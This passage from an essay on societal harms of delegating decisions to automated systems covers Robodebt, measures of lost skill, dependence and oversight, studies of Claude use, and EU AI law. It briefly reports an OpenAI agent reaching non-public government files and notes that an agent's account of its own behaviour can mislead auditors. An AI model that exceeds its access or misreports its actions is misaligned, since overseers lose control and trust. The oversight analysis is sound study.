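The government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, finally rejected averaging in September 2019. In a second court case, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt, and in November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

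Public bodies learned about Robodebt fairly early because recipients got letters and complained. Some failures give no such warning. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. The access was discovered some time afterward, and the public was told later still. Until then, neither the press nor the public could ask anyone to account for it.

### What the refunds did not repair

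The refunds averaged nearly $2,000 per person, but they did not undo the months of fear, the hours spent looking for old payslips or the visits from debt collectors. The press had also reported the suicide of one young man. Some recipients owed money, though perhaps less than the cost of recovering it. These individual harms add up to a very large collective harm.

The societal harm was that departments spent years applying a rule that contradicted an act of parliament. Cabinet approved the scheme without an accurate description of it, officials misled the Ombudsman, and tribunal rulings affected only the cases they decided. Australians who had never claimed a benefit also relied on these institutions to keep the government within the law, and refunds could not restore that protection.

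Repairing oversight requires changes to the institutions themselves. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says that the government has reformed the budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since Robodebt better protect individual rights and may help with systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes.

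### Software or officials?

Robodebt's failure could be explained largely without mentioning computers. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina argues that people failed to understand the machine's limits, and that the machine itself did not fail. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that Robodebt was not an AI system. Its averaging was simple arithmetic, and officials could have predicted the errors, as some did, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

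Officials' choices made the programme unlawful. In 2015 the department ran a version that used staff instead of software, and it could also base a debt on the employer's figures if the recipient did not respond. Software had compared tax and benefit data for years without leading to debts of this kind, as long as officers investigated the discrepancies.

Automation made the unlawful rule far more harmful. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, 866,857 cases would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, a rate at which it could cover them all in 43 weeks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because officers who averaged incomes by hand would have worked faster than officers who called employers. The department also had to bring in many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly. Still, the expected savings depended on keeping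 staff out of the reviews, and the plan would hardly have been attractive without automation.

The royal commission concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is compatible with Green's view that human reviewers give false comfort, because the officers in the old process did much more than confirm a result on a screen. They collected new evidence, and that part of their work prevented false debts. An official who merely approved each averaged debt would have added little protection.

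Many people were involved, so it took eleven years to establish who was responsible, even though the software was simple enough for anyone to understand. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. One of the two had misled the policy department in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

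### How automation can help oversight

Officials who decide without software can also be hard to check. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge in Miami and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Each judge could give reasons for each decision, but nobody reading a single file would have seen the disparity.

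Software that applies one rule is easier to audit than a group of officials. If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 of an office's 100,000 decisions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the office's error rate is below 1%. But if 100 officials made those decisions, her sample contains only about three files from each, and one official could be refusing valid claims without her noticing. If software made the decisions by one fixed rule, she could run all 100,000 claims through a corrected version and find every claimant who had lost money.

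In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make a similar argument about bias. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant, such as her sex, and see whether the algorithm's answer changes. Nobody can repeat a human decision this way, because an official who knows about the test will behave differently.

Robodebt partly supports this view. Because one rule had produced the debts, a single change of policy could lead to refunds for 381,000 people. If officials had made that many separate misjudgements, correcting them would have meant reopening every file. But applying one rule to everyone had also spread the error. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission described the system as extremely rigid, because the coded rules stayed in place until people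 changed them.

Records help only if somebody outside the organisation can use them. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents to the royal commission, which could demand them by law. The Ombudsman had needed only a few of these six years earlier. Delegation is therefore likely to strengthen oversight when several conditions hold:

- Independent experts can compare the system's rules with the law. The royal commission recommended this for automated government services, and in 2015 it would have exposed the averaging.
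- The organisation records the data, the version of the software and any human changes behind each decision, and cannot alter the record later.
- People know that software decided their case, understand the reasons and can challenge them. A successful challenge leads to a review of the rule as well as the single decision.
- Auditors can get the records without the organisation's cooperation and have enough time and knowledge to examine them. The commission suggested a public body for this purpose.
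- The organisation can switch the system off while it corrects a fault, which a hospital without enough triage nurses cannot do.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a fixed rule like averaging. An AI agent has no complete list of rules to publish, and, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, its account of its own behaviour can be misleading. Auditors would have to compare that account with a separate log of its actions and test the agent on sample cases. They could learn more from these tests than from interviewing an official, since they could repeat a case with one fact changed, but they would have to rerun them whenever the developer updated the model.

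## How societal harms from delegation could be measured

Measuring whether delegation has harmed a society requires comparing what happened when people handed certain decisions to automated systems with what would have happened if they had kept those decisions or handed over fewer. Only the first can be observed, so anyone measuring the harm has to estimate the second.

Drug trials face the same problem, because nobody can observe one patient both taking a drug and not taking it. Researchers address this by giving the drug to a random half of a large group. The same method works for programmers or schoolchildren, but it is hard to apply to countries, because there are fewer than 200 of them, they differ in many ways, and they influence one another. For example, a country that banned AI agents would still import software that agents had written.

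Comparing firms within one country can miss the harm. Suppose most firms buy software and stop training juniors, and the number of experienced applicants falls by 30%. Firms that never bought the software recruit from the same pool, so they also get 30% fewer applicants. A researcher who compares the two groups will find no difference and may conclude that the software had no effect.

### Four common errors

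Averaging individual scores can hide the loss of a skill that only a few people had. Suppose an electricity company tests its 200 engineers on restarting the grid without software, and an engineer needs a score of at least 90 to be able to do it. Ten years ago, 20 engineers scored 95 and the rest scored 50, for an average of 54.5. Today all 200 score 60, so the average has risen even though none of them can restart the grid without software.

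People can also easily choose a baseline that suits their argument. Suppose a benefits office normally got 2% of its decisions wrong, but got 5% wrong in one year with a terrible backlog. With software, it gets 3% wrong. The office can claim that its error rate has fallen by 40%, and its critics can claim that it has risen by 50%.

Sometimes it is unclear which baseline is the right one. A panellist quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members then get fewer transplants, and some die waiting. The formula does great harm compared with giving everyone an accurate blood test. But that test is expensive, and these patients' insurance might not have paid for it, so the formula may do much less harm compared with the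 care they would really have received.

A third error is to mistake relocation for loss. If 12 nurses who can sort emergency patients without software leave a hospital, and nine of them join the regional ambulance service, the region has lost only three nurses with that skill. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow may also reflect relocation rather than loss. Kallel and El Louadi suggest checking this by following several public sites at once, or by making agreements with companies to get data on what programmers now discuss in private.

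Finally, people extrapolate long trends from short studies. In the Polish colonoscopy study, unaided detection fell by six percentage points between one three-month period and the next. If it kept falling at that rate, the doctors would find no adenomas within a year, which is absurd. Short studies can also understate harm. A profession that stops training beginners loses few experts in the first five years, so a five-year study would find little wrong.

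### Measuring skill

The most direct way to measure lost skill is to take the system away, test how people perform, and test them again after some practice. A single test can't distinguish people who are out of practice from people who no longer know how to do the work. Suppose translators were 90% accurate before they had software and 70% accurate on their first day without it. If they are back at 88% after two weeks of practice, they were out of practice, but if they are still at 72%, they have lost skill that will take much longer to rebuild. The researcher also needs to test a similar group that never used the software, in case the texts have become harder.

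This measures individuals. For society, a count of the people who could take over is more useful, as in the example of the endoscopists. Aviation has a rough version of this count. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, so an airline can look up who is in practice. The rule measures practice rather than ability, but it is easy to apply, and few other professions have anything similar.

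A regional count of reserve staff must count each person only once. If three hospitals each name the same retired nurse as their reserve, each plan looks adequate on its own, but two of the hospitals will have no reserve in a regional failure.

### Measuring dependence

A hospital can measure its dependence on triage software by switching it off for an evening and recording how much of the normal service staff can provide. It should also record the time and cost of restoring the service without the software, which differ from those of repairing it. Amazon's engineers repaired their database within about three hours in October 2025, but that repair time doesn't measure how long the affected banks could have managed without the database.

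The result is better expressed as a series than as a single figure. A hospital might manage 40% of its normal service after an hour, 60% after a week by calling in retired staff, and 100% only after 14 months of hiring and training. A drill can measure the first figure, but the others are estimates. Drills also tend to overstate how well the hospital would cope, since managers schedule them for quiet evenings when neighbouring hospitals can take the overflow.

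Supplier concentration is easier to calculate. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four suppliers of triage software each have 25% of the market, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. If three of the four suppliers build their products on the same language model, the shares by model are 75% and 25%, and the index rises to 6,250. A regulator who looked only at brand names would greatly underestimate how many hospitals could fail at the same time.

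Even different models can make the same mistakes, so the correlation of their errors needs its own measurement. Suppose two systems each misjudge 5% of patients. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same patient 0.25% of the time. If tests show that this happens 2% of the time, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.02 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.37$$

If one system misjudges a patient, there is a 40% chance that the other will too, so a second opinion is much less useful than it seems. To calculate this, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, which are easy to find for exam questions but hard to find for decisions such as whom to hire.

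### Measuring oversight

Many governments already publish the share of appealed decisions that tribunals reverse, but this figure is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people appeal a benefits office's decisions in one year, and the tribunal reverses 300 of them, or 30%. The office then starts explaining in its letters how to appeal. The next year 3,000 people appeal, and the tribunal reverses 600 decisions, or 20%. The rate has fallen by a third, although twice as many people have had an error corrected. Unless someone independent checks a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, we can't tell whether a falling rate means better decisions, more appeals or a tribunal less willing to reverse decisions.

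Another measure is how long the public takes to learn that a system has gone wrong. Robodebt does fairly well on this measure, since newspapers were reporting the problem within about four months, but the government took almost three more years to stop the scheme. The time to correction is therefore worth recording separately.

Average times to disclosure are biased downward because they leave out failures that nobody has discovered yet. If ten systems failed last year and the public has heard about only the two disclosed fastest, the average will be misleadingly short. It would be fairer to report how many of the failures that began in a given year had become public after one year, three years and so on, and to revise the figures as older failures emerge.

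### A test with fifty planted errors

Planted errors avoid some of these problems, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Suppose an office gives its reviewers 1,000 automated decisions that include 50 planted errors. The reviewers catch 40 of them in the first year. Two years later, in a new test with 50 different errors, they catch 25.

With a detection rate of $p$ and $n$ planted errors, a rough 95% confidence interval is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

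| | Errors caught | Detection rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 of 50 | 80% | 69% to 91% |
| Third year | 25 of 50 | 50% | 36% to 64% |

The fall is 30 percentage points, with an interval from about 12 to 48, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the office can't say whether the fall was modest or dramatic. A test of this size would also miss a slow decline. The office would need about 1,100 planted errors in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%.

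The interval also assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. If the office has only five reviewers and two account for most of the misses, the test has in effect sampled five people, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates.

The test doesn't show why detection fell. The reviewers may have come to trust the software too much, as people worried about delegation would expect. Or the office may have cut the time allowed per decision, replaced experienced staff or planted subtler errors. To separate these explanations, the office could reuse some of the errors planted in the first year with new reviewers, and have a comparison group decide similar cases without seeing the software's answer.

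Results for the public can improve even when reviewing gets worse. Suppose the software made 50 real errors per 1,000 decisions in the first year and 10 in the third. If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, they let 10 through in the first year and five in the third. But reviewers tend to miss rare errors, so they may catch a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones, which made up one decision in twenty.

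The test covers only one office and one stage of review, so it cannot by itself measure harm to society. An appeal tribunal or a newspaper might catch errors that the reviewers miss. It would be much more worrying if many offices ran the same test, detection fell in most of them, and appeals and audits did not catch the missed errors. No government seems to publish such results, although the test would cost little compared with the systems it checks.

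### How people use Claude

Most of these measurements require organising a test, but AI companies can instead observe real use on a large scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations, and they checked its classifications against human ones.

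The study measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. It found a severe risk of the first kind in about one conversation in 1,300, of the second in one in 2,100, and of the third in one in 6,000. An example of the third is a user who has Claude write an emotional message to a partner and sends it word for word. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

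Severe cases were rare, though one in 1,300 still amounts to over 1,100 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which is a good reason not to measure harm by customer satisfaction.

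The study measures a risk to individuals, and mostly can't show what they did afterwards. It also can't compare what happened with what would have happened if they hadn't consulted an AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have thought it over alone or asked a friend, whose advice could have been good or bad.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is more closely related to delegation. It used records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and from other companies' agents built on Claude. Half of Claude Code's working periods lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

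Users also gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its working periods compared with 5% for new users.

This could reflect approval fatigue, or users may have learned to supervise well and step in only when something looks wrong. The records don't show how many mistakes users missed, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Planting errors and counting how many users catch could distinguish the two. The comparison also has a selection problem, since people who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

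In both studies, Anthropic measured its own product, using data it controls and its own model for much of the classifying. It also has a commercial interest in the results. It published some unflattering findings, including the rise in potentially disempowering conversations, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations or find out what the company chose not to study. The results also cover only people who use Claude. To learn about a whole country, researchers would need comparable data from several developers and from people who use none of their products.

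### What experts expect

Where there are no observations, researchers can ask experts. In a Delphi study, panellists answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 AI specialists from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the panellists who claimed expertise in it divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

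One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered or becoming mentally enfeebled. The panel included 127 people who claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks judged most severe, but the panel's average estimate of the probability that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome was between 5% and 10%, assuming governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

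That figure is alarming for such a gradual harm, and the panellists' comments suggest that they were not all estimating the same thing. One had in mind a slow loss of human influence that cheap safeguards would do little to prevent. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to need millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch off. The scale did little to resolve these differences, because its ten areas of harm included deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not lost skill or dependence.

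Saeri and colleagues say that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panellists' agreement is much weaker evidence than 127 independent observations would be, because they have mostly read the same research and the method shows them each other's answers. They may also be more worried than most of their colleagues, since some nominated themselves and all chose which risks to rate. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do.

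The ranking of risks also depends on what panellists are asked. When they could name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth by estimated severity.

Expert judgement can still help to decide what to measure first, and it would be more useful if experts were asked questions whose answers somebody could later check. For example, a panel could estimate how many hours a region's hospitals could sort patients without software in 2030, and its estimates could be scored that year. Estimates of how severe the loss of human agency will be by 2030 would be hard to score, because that question will be as hard to answer then as it is now.

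### What companies disclose

Another indirect source is what companies tell the public. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the annual reports and other documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and of 100 more drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They used a language model to look for passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked its classifications.

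Among the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI, six acknowledged overreliance and four acknowledged the loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 smaller companies sampled mentioned the loss of human agency, so the best estimate for the top 1,000 is four companies, or 0.4%. But the true rate among the smaller companies could be up to about 3% even though the sample found none, so the figure for the top 1,000 could be as high as 3.1%.

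Experts in the Delphi study rated the responsibility of organisations that deploy AI for addressing this risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average. Of the top 100 companies, 96 deploy AI, and about 4% of those acknowledged the risk.

These figures measure only the attention that companies are willing to show. One bank may practise working without its software every month and never mention it in an annual report, while another may copy a paragraph about human agency from its lawyers and do nothing. A rise from 4% to 40% after a change in reporting rules would not be evidence that the harm had grown. The sample also leaves out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the gap between the figures for discrimination and loss of agency is what one would expect if companies mostly report harms for which an identifiable person could sue them.

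Newspapers and share prices are even less useful for measuring these harms. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks into recurring topics to test whether news about each type of risk affected share returns. No topic matched the category that contains overreliance and loss of human agency, so the study could not test that category. A country usually becomes dependent on automated systems gradually, so there is seldom a specific event for newspapers to report, as there is with an outage.

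### Estimating how sharply people cut their effort

The knowledge-collapse model depends on the elasticity of effort, which has not been measured. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating it from differences in when organisations adopt AI systems.

Suppose 40 software firms use an assistant that answers 60% of technical questions correctly. Twenty of them switch in January to one that answers 75% correctly, and the other 20 will switch a year later. Before the change, engineers in both groups publish an average of 10 solutions a year. In the following year, the early group averages seven and the waiting group nine. Without the switch, the early group would probably also have averaged nine, so the better assistant reduced publishing from nine to seven, or by about 22%. Accuracy rose by 25%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.9.

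The calculation uses published solutions because private work adds nothing to the shared stock of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi would also count documentation, contributions to shared software and the variety of problems that people discuss in public. A fall of 22% could mean that everyone publishes a little less or that some people have stopped completely. Kallel and El Louadi want to know which, because they think a collapse is driven mostly by the people who stop.

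The usual statistical method can go wrong when the second group switches, because it then uses the first group as part of the comparison. If the first group's publishing is still declining, the second group's fall will look smaller than it is. Kallel and El Louadi recommend newer methods that avoid this.

Other problems are harder to fix. As with Stack Overflow, engineers may only have moved their explanations somewhere private. A study of one or two years measures the short-term response, while the model depends on the response over decades, during which professions may change their rules and habits. Because the 0.9 measures the response to accuracy and not to the return on effort, it can't be compared with the model's critical value of 4. To get closer to the model's number, researchers would need a change unrelated to AI that affects how people divide their effort between private and public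 work. Kallel and El Louadi suggest changes in professional licensing, though they admit this is speculative.

The proposal is still worth carrying out because it could show where to look for harm. If the theory is right, public contributions should fall steeply in fields where AI is accurate and people work only for the immediate result, and much less where licences, liability or reputation keep them learning. An equal fall in every field would count against the theory, and it would count against it even more if people used the time they saved to publish solutions to harder problems.

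### Combining the measures in an index

Governments might want to combine so many measures into one score. The best-known model is the Rule of Law Index. To produce it, the World Justice Project, an American organisation, surveys the public and legal experts in more than 140 countries, scores each country on eight factors, such as limits on government power and the quality of civil justice, and averages the eight scores into a number between 0 and 1.

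One advantage of an index of this kind is that journalists and legislators who would never read a table of error correlations will notice that their country has dropped 15 places. Averaging also cancels out some of the random error in the separate measures, and an official who wants to manipulate the result has to manipulate several measures instead of one.

The main objection is that good results in one area can hide a collapse in another. Suppose a country scores 80 out of 100 for skill, for independence from single suppliers and for oversight. Ten years later it scores 95, 95 and 50. The average is still 80, although nobody can now check what the systems decide. A geometric mean, which the United Nations has used for its Human Development Index since 2010, penalises uneven scores, but here it falls only to about 77. Reporting only the lowest score would reveal the problem but leave out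 the results in the other areas.

Choosing how to weight the measures in an average is also difficult. Equal weights treat ten points of skill as worth ten points of oversight, and no measurement can show whether that is right. People who disagree about what society has a stake in will want different weights, and readers who see only a single published number can easily overlook that someone chose them.

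National scores can also be too coarse to show a failure in one large department. Australia stayed among the dozen or so highest-scoring countries in the Rule of Law Index throughout the Robodebt years. That ranking was reasonable, since most of Australia's courts and agencies were working well, but an index of delegation would probably miss such a failure too.

Kallel and El Louadi prefer what they call a dashboard, which keeps the measures separate and follows each one for years, so that a temporary dip after people adopt a new tool isn't mistaken for a lasting decline. They would look for a persistent gap between two of the measures as a warning sign, with workers in a field producing more and more while contributing less and less to shared knowledge.

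## What law can do when no single person can show a loss

Suppose a survey finds that one region's hospitals can no longer sort emergency patients without software. A resident who reads about it has good reason to worry, but she can do little in court. Courts mostly hear people who can show that somebody infringed their rights or caused them a loss, and she can't yet show either.

### Why individual claims miss it

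Smuha names three problems with relying on individual claims: the knowledge gap, the threshold problem and the egocentrism problem.

A job applicant who gets a polite refusal doesn't know that software ranked her, let alone that it marks down anyone with a gap in their CV. Even if she suspects this, she would need other applicants' results to prove it, and only the employer and its supplier have those.

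The threshold problem arises when a loss is too small to sue over. Suppose a region has 2 million residents, and each year there is a 5% chance of a long software failure that would cost them a total of 120 million euros. The expected loss is 6 million euros a year, or 3 euros per resident. Nobody would sue over 3 euros, and many courts would not treat the risk alone as a loss.

The egocentrism problem arises when the person who holds a right gives it up for a private benefit. A borrower lets software decide on her loan because she gets the answer in a minute instead of a week. EU data protection law generally protects people from wholly automated decisions of this importance, but she can consent to one and still ask for human review. Her consent settles only her own interest. Most customers make the same choice, so the bank keeps only a few of the loan officers who knew how to judge an unusual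 business. A baker with an irregular income may then find nobody who can assess his application properly.

Better individual remedies would help with the first two problems. A law can make employers tell applicants that software ranked them, and a group action can combine many small claims. Since 2023, approved consumer organisations in the EU have been able to ask a court to stop a company's unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money. But these court actions apply only to companies that have broken a rule, so they cannot be used against the bank, which has broken none, or against a benefits office that overpays people by mistake, because it is not a company.

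### Borrowing from environmental law

Environmental lawyers have faced these problems before. As Smuha points out, a person may not know or care about pollution that also affects other countries and future generations, and the damage may come from many emissions that are each fairly harmless. European lawmakers therefore stopped relying only on injured neighbours to bring claims. Smuha suggests adapting several of their mechanisms to AI.

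| Mechanism | In environmental law | Smuha's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Authorities assess projects with significant effects before approving them | Public bodies assess effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law before they design or buy a system |
| Monitoring | The European Environment Agency publishes independent information | A new or existing agency tracks the long-term effects of AI on society |
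| Information | Anyone can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason | Anyone can request information about systems in public use, including those bought from companies |
| Participation | The public comments, and the authority takes the comments into account | The public comments on planned systems and receives reasons for the decision |
| Court review | Members of the public can challenge unlawful decisions | Anyone can challenge a decision that breaks these rules, without showing personal harm |

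Under such rules, the benefits office that counted late wages in the wrong month would have had to publish its plans before buying the software. A payroll clerk could have pointed out that some employers pay late. If the office had published nothing, any resident could have asked a court to review the purchase, even one who had never claimed a benefit.

These mechanisms have limits even in environmental law. An authority may still build a damaging motorway after properly assessing it. Smuha acknowledges that several jurisdictions have not fully provided the right to court review. In 2017 a UN committee found that the EU had not fully met its duties under the Aarhus Convention, the treaty that established these environmental rights.

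Participation can also favour those with the most time and money. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* raises this concern about the EU's rules for online platforms and predicts that unequal resources will shape whose views count. A software supplier can send ten specialists to a consultation, while an association of benefit claimants may have one volunteer.

### Where the analogy fails

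Inspectors can measure air pollution, and EU law limits the annual average of fine particles to 25 micrograms per cubic metre, a limit that falls to 10 in 2030. Nobody can set a comparable limit for a society's loss of judgement. Smuha accepts that the harms she describes are harder to measure, and suggests breaking abstract interests such as the rule of law into parts that an agency can assess.

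Some of these harms are easier to write rules about than others. A legislature could require every hospital to show that it can sort patients for 72 hours without software, and an inspector could test this in a drill. A rule about whether citizens still understand how their government makes decisions would be much harder to write.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Pollution is usually an unwanted by-product, so a factory can fit a filter and go on making steel. With delegation, the benefit and the harm often come from the same change. For example, software saves a hospital money by letting the hospital employ fewer triage nurses. The baseline is also less clear than it is for pollution, where it is clean air, because a benefits office without software still makes mistakes.

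Environmental assessments suit large projects at a known place and time, but a hospital may come to depend on automated systems through twenty small purchases and a series of updates, none of which seems to need an assessment. EU environmental law partly addresses this problem by requiring authorities to assess whole plans and programmes as well as individual projects. A ministry could likewise assess its ten-year automation plan, including the staff it expects to lose, instead of assessing each contract separately.

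### What the AI Act requires, and when

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that the EU chose binding rules while other governments mostly relied on guidelines and recommendations. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but as of October 2026 many of the provisions most relevant to delegation do not yet apply.

The Act also excludes some automated decisions. According to the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate its output. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside this definition. The Act would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or the benefits office's faulty income rule. Smuha warned in 2021 that remedies limited to AI might be less effective than general ones for harms that other technologies can also cause.

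Two of the Act's duties matter most here. Both apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used to assess benefit claims, rank job applicants or sort emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can understand its output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. This is useful only if human review works, which is often doubtful. Article 27 requires public bodies and certain companies, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people and what they will do if that harm occurs.

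The Article 27 assessment resembles Smuha's proposal but is narrower. It covers harm to people and groups, so a hospital could complete it without considering whether its region would still have enough triage nurses. The hospital must report the results to a supervisory authority, and public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. The Act gives the public no right to comment before the system is used.

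*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and public benefits. The design rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under a grace period, a company that first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

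The Omnibus also weakened a duty related to lost skill. The original Act required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI know enough about it. The new version requires only measures to "support the development" of this knowledge, and employers need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small firms the expense. Neither version requires staff to be able to do the work without AI.

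The final Act is better in one respect than the draft Smuha criticised, which gave citizens no right to complain to the supervisory authority. Now anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, whether or not the system affected them, but the Act doesn't entitle them to a ruling.

### "Society as a whole"

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Some of these rules concern systemic risk, which *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* paraphrases as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and can spread at scale. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

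Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission alone supervises such models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission can use these strong powers without anyone having to show a personal loss. But the definition concerns what the most capable models can do, and a society can also become dependent on mediocre ones. If every hospital in a region relies on the same small triage model, the region may be in serious trouble even though the model took far less computing power to train. The Commission can classify further models as posing systemic risk, and may consider how many businesses use them, but it must still find high-impact capabilities or an equivalent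 impact.

The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, singles out four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether there are other risks, which could include dependence.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, uses "systemic risk" in another sense. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their systemic risks, undergo independent audits, publish reports and give approved researchers access to data. These duties come closer to Smuha's idea of public monitoring than anything in the AI Act.

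In November 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that its shop could not pose systemic risks because, unlike a bank, it was not part of a system through which failures could spread. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the court held that “systemic” refers to the scale of the effects. A platform can therefore pose a systemic risk on its own if the harm could reach a large share of the people in the EU.

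The court's test helps because it does not require an identifiable victim. But it depends on how many people are affected, so it doesn't distinguish a societal harm from a very large collective one. The Act also lists the risks platforms must assess: illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, and health and well-being. Lost skill and dependence are not on the list. Palumbo thinks the judgment implies the list is complete, whereas PPC Land's *Systemic risk* describes it as open-ended.

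The two laws now overlap. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the European Union starts its examination of the system with the platform's risk assessment. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, the Commission extended its case against X to the chatbot Grok, asking whether the company had assessed the risks before introducing a feature. National enforcement has been less active. Germany's coordinator acted on 1.3% of complaints in its first full year and imposed no fines.

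### A Swedish view of the gap

Sweden's National Board of Trade thinks these laws miss a category of risk. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) argues that many lawful design choices in AI systems that recommend, rank and generate content can together change how a population thinks and behaves. Authorities that supervise products look for defects, and those that supervise platforms look mainly for illegal content and procedural failures, but no authority is responsible for monitoring the combined effect.

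The Board cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections, in which reminders to vote produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes, or about one for every 180 users. This shows how an effect that is tiny for each person can matter in total. However, the reminders were simple messages, not the work of an AI system that adapts to each user, and many people would call the result a benefit. The Board also acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how large and harmful some of the effects it describes, such as filter bubbles, are.

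Its argument also concerns influence over users, so it applies only partly to delegation. A firm that lets software check its accounts is not being manipulated. But the legal gap is similar, since each of 4,000 firms can lawfully stop training junior staff, and no authority is required to assess the combined effect.

The gap is narrower in finance, where some duties apply before any customer has lost money. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier, and to have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports important services. A similar duty for hospitals would deal with much of the dependence on triage software.

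The Board wants authorities to recognise collective societal risks and to use existing rules more consistently, especially those on platforms. It proposes no new law, and says that any new measure should rest on evidence that its effects can be measured and verified. This condition could rule out action on the gradual effects that the Board finds hard to measure.

### An American court and 6,332 false alerts

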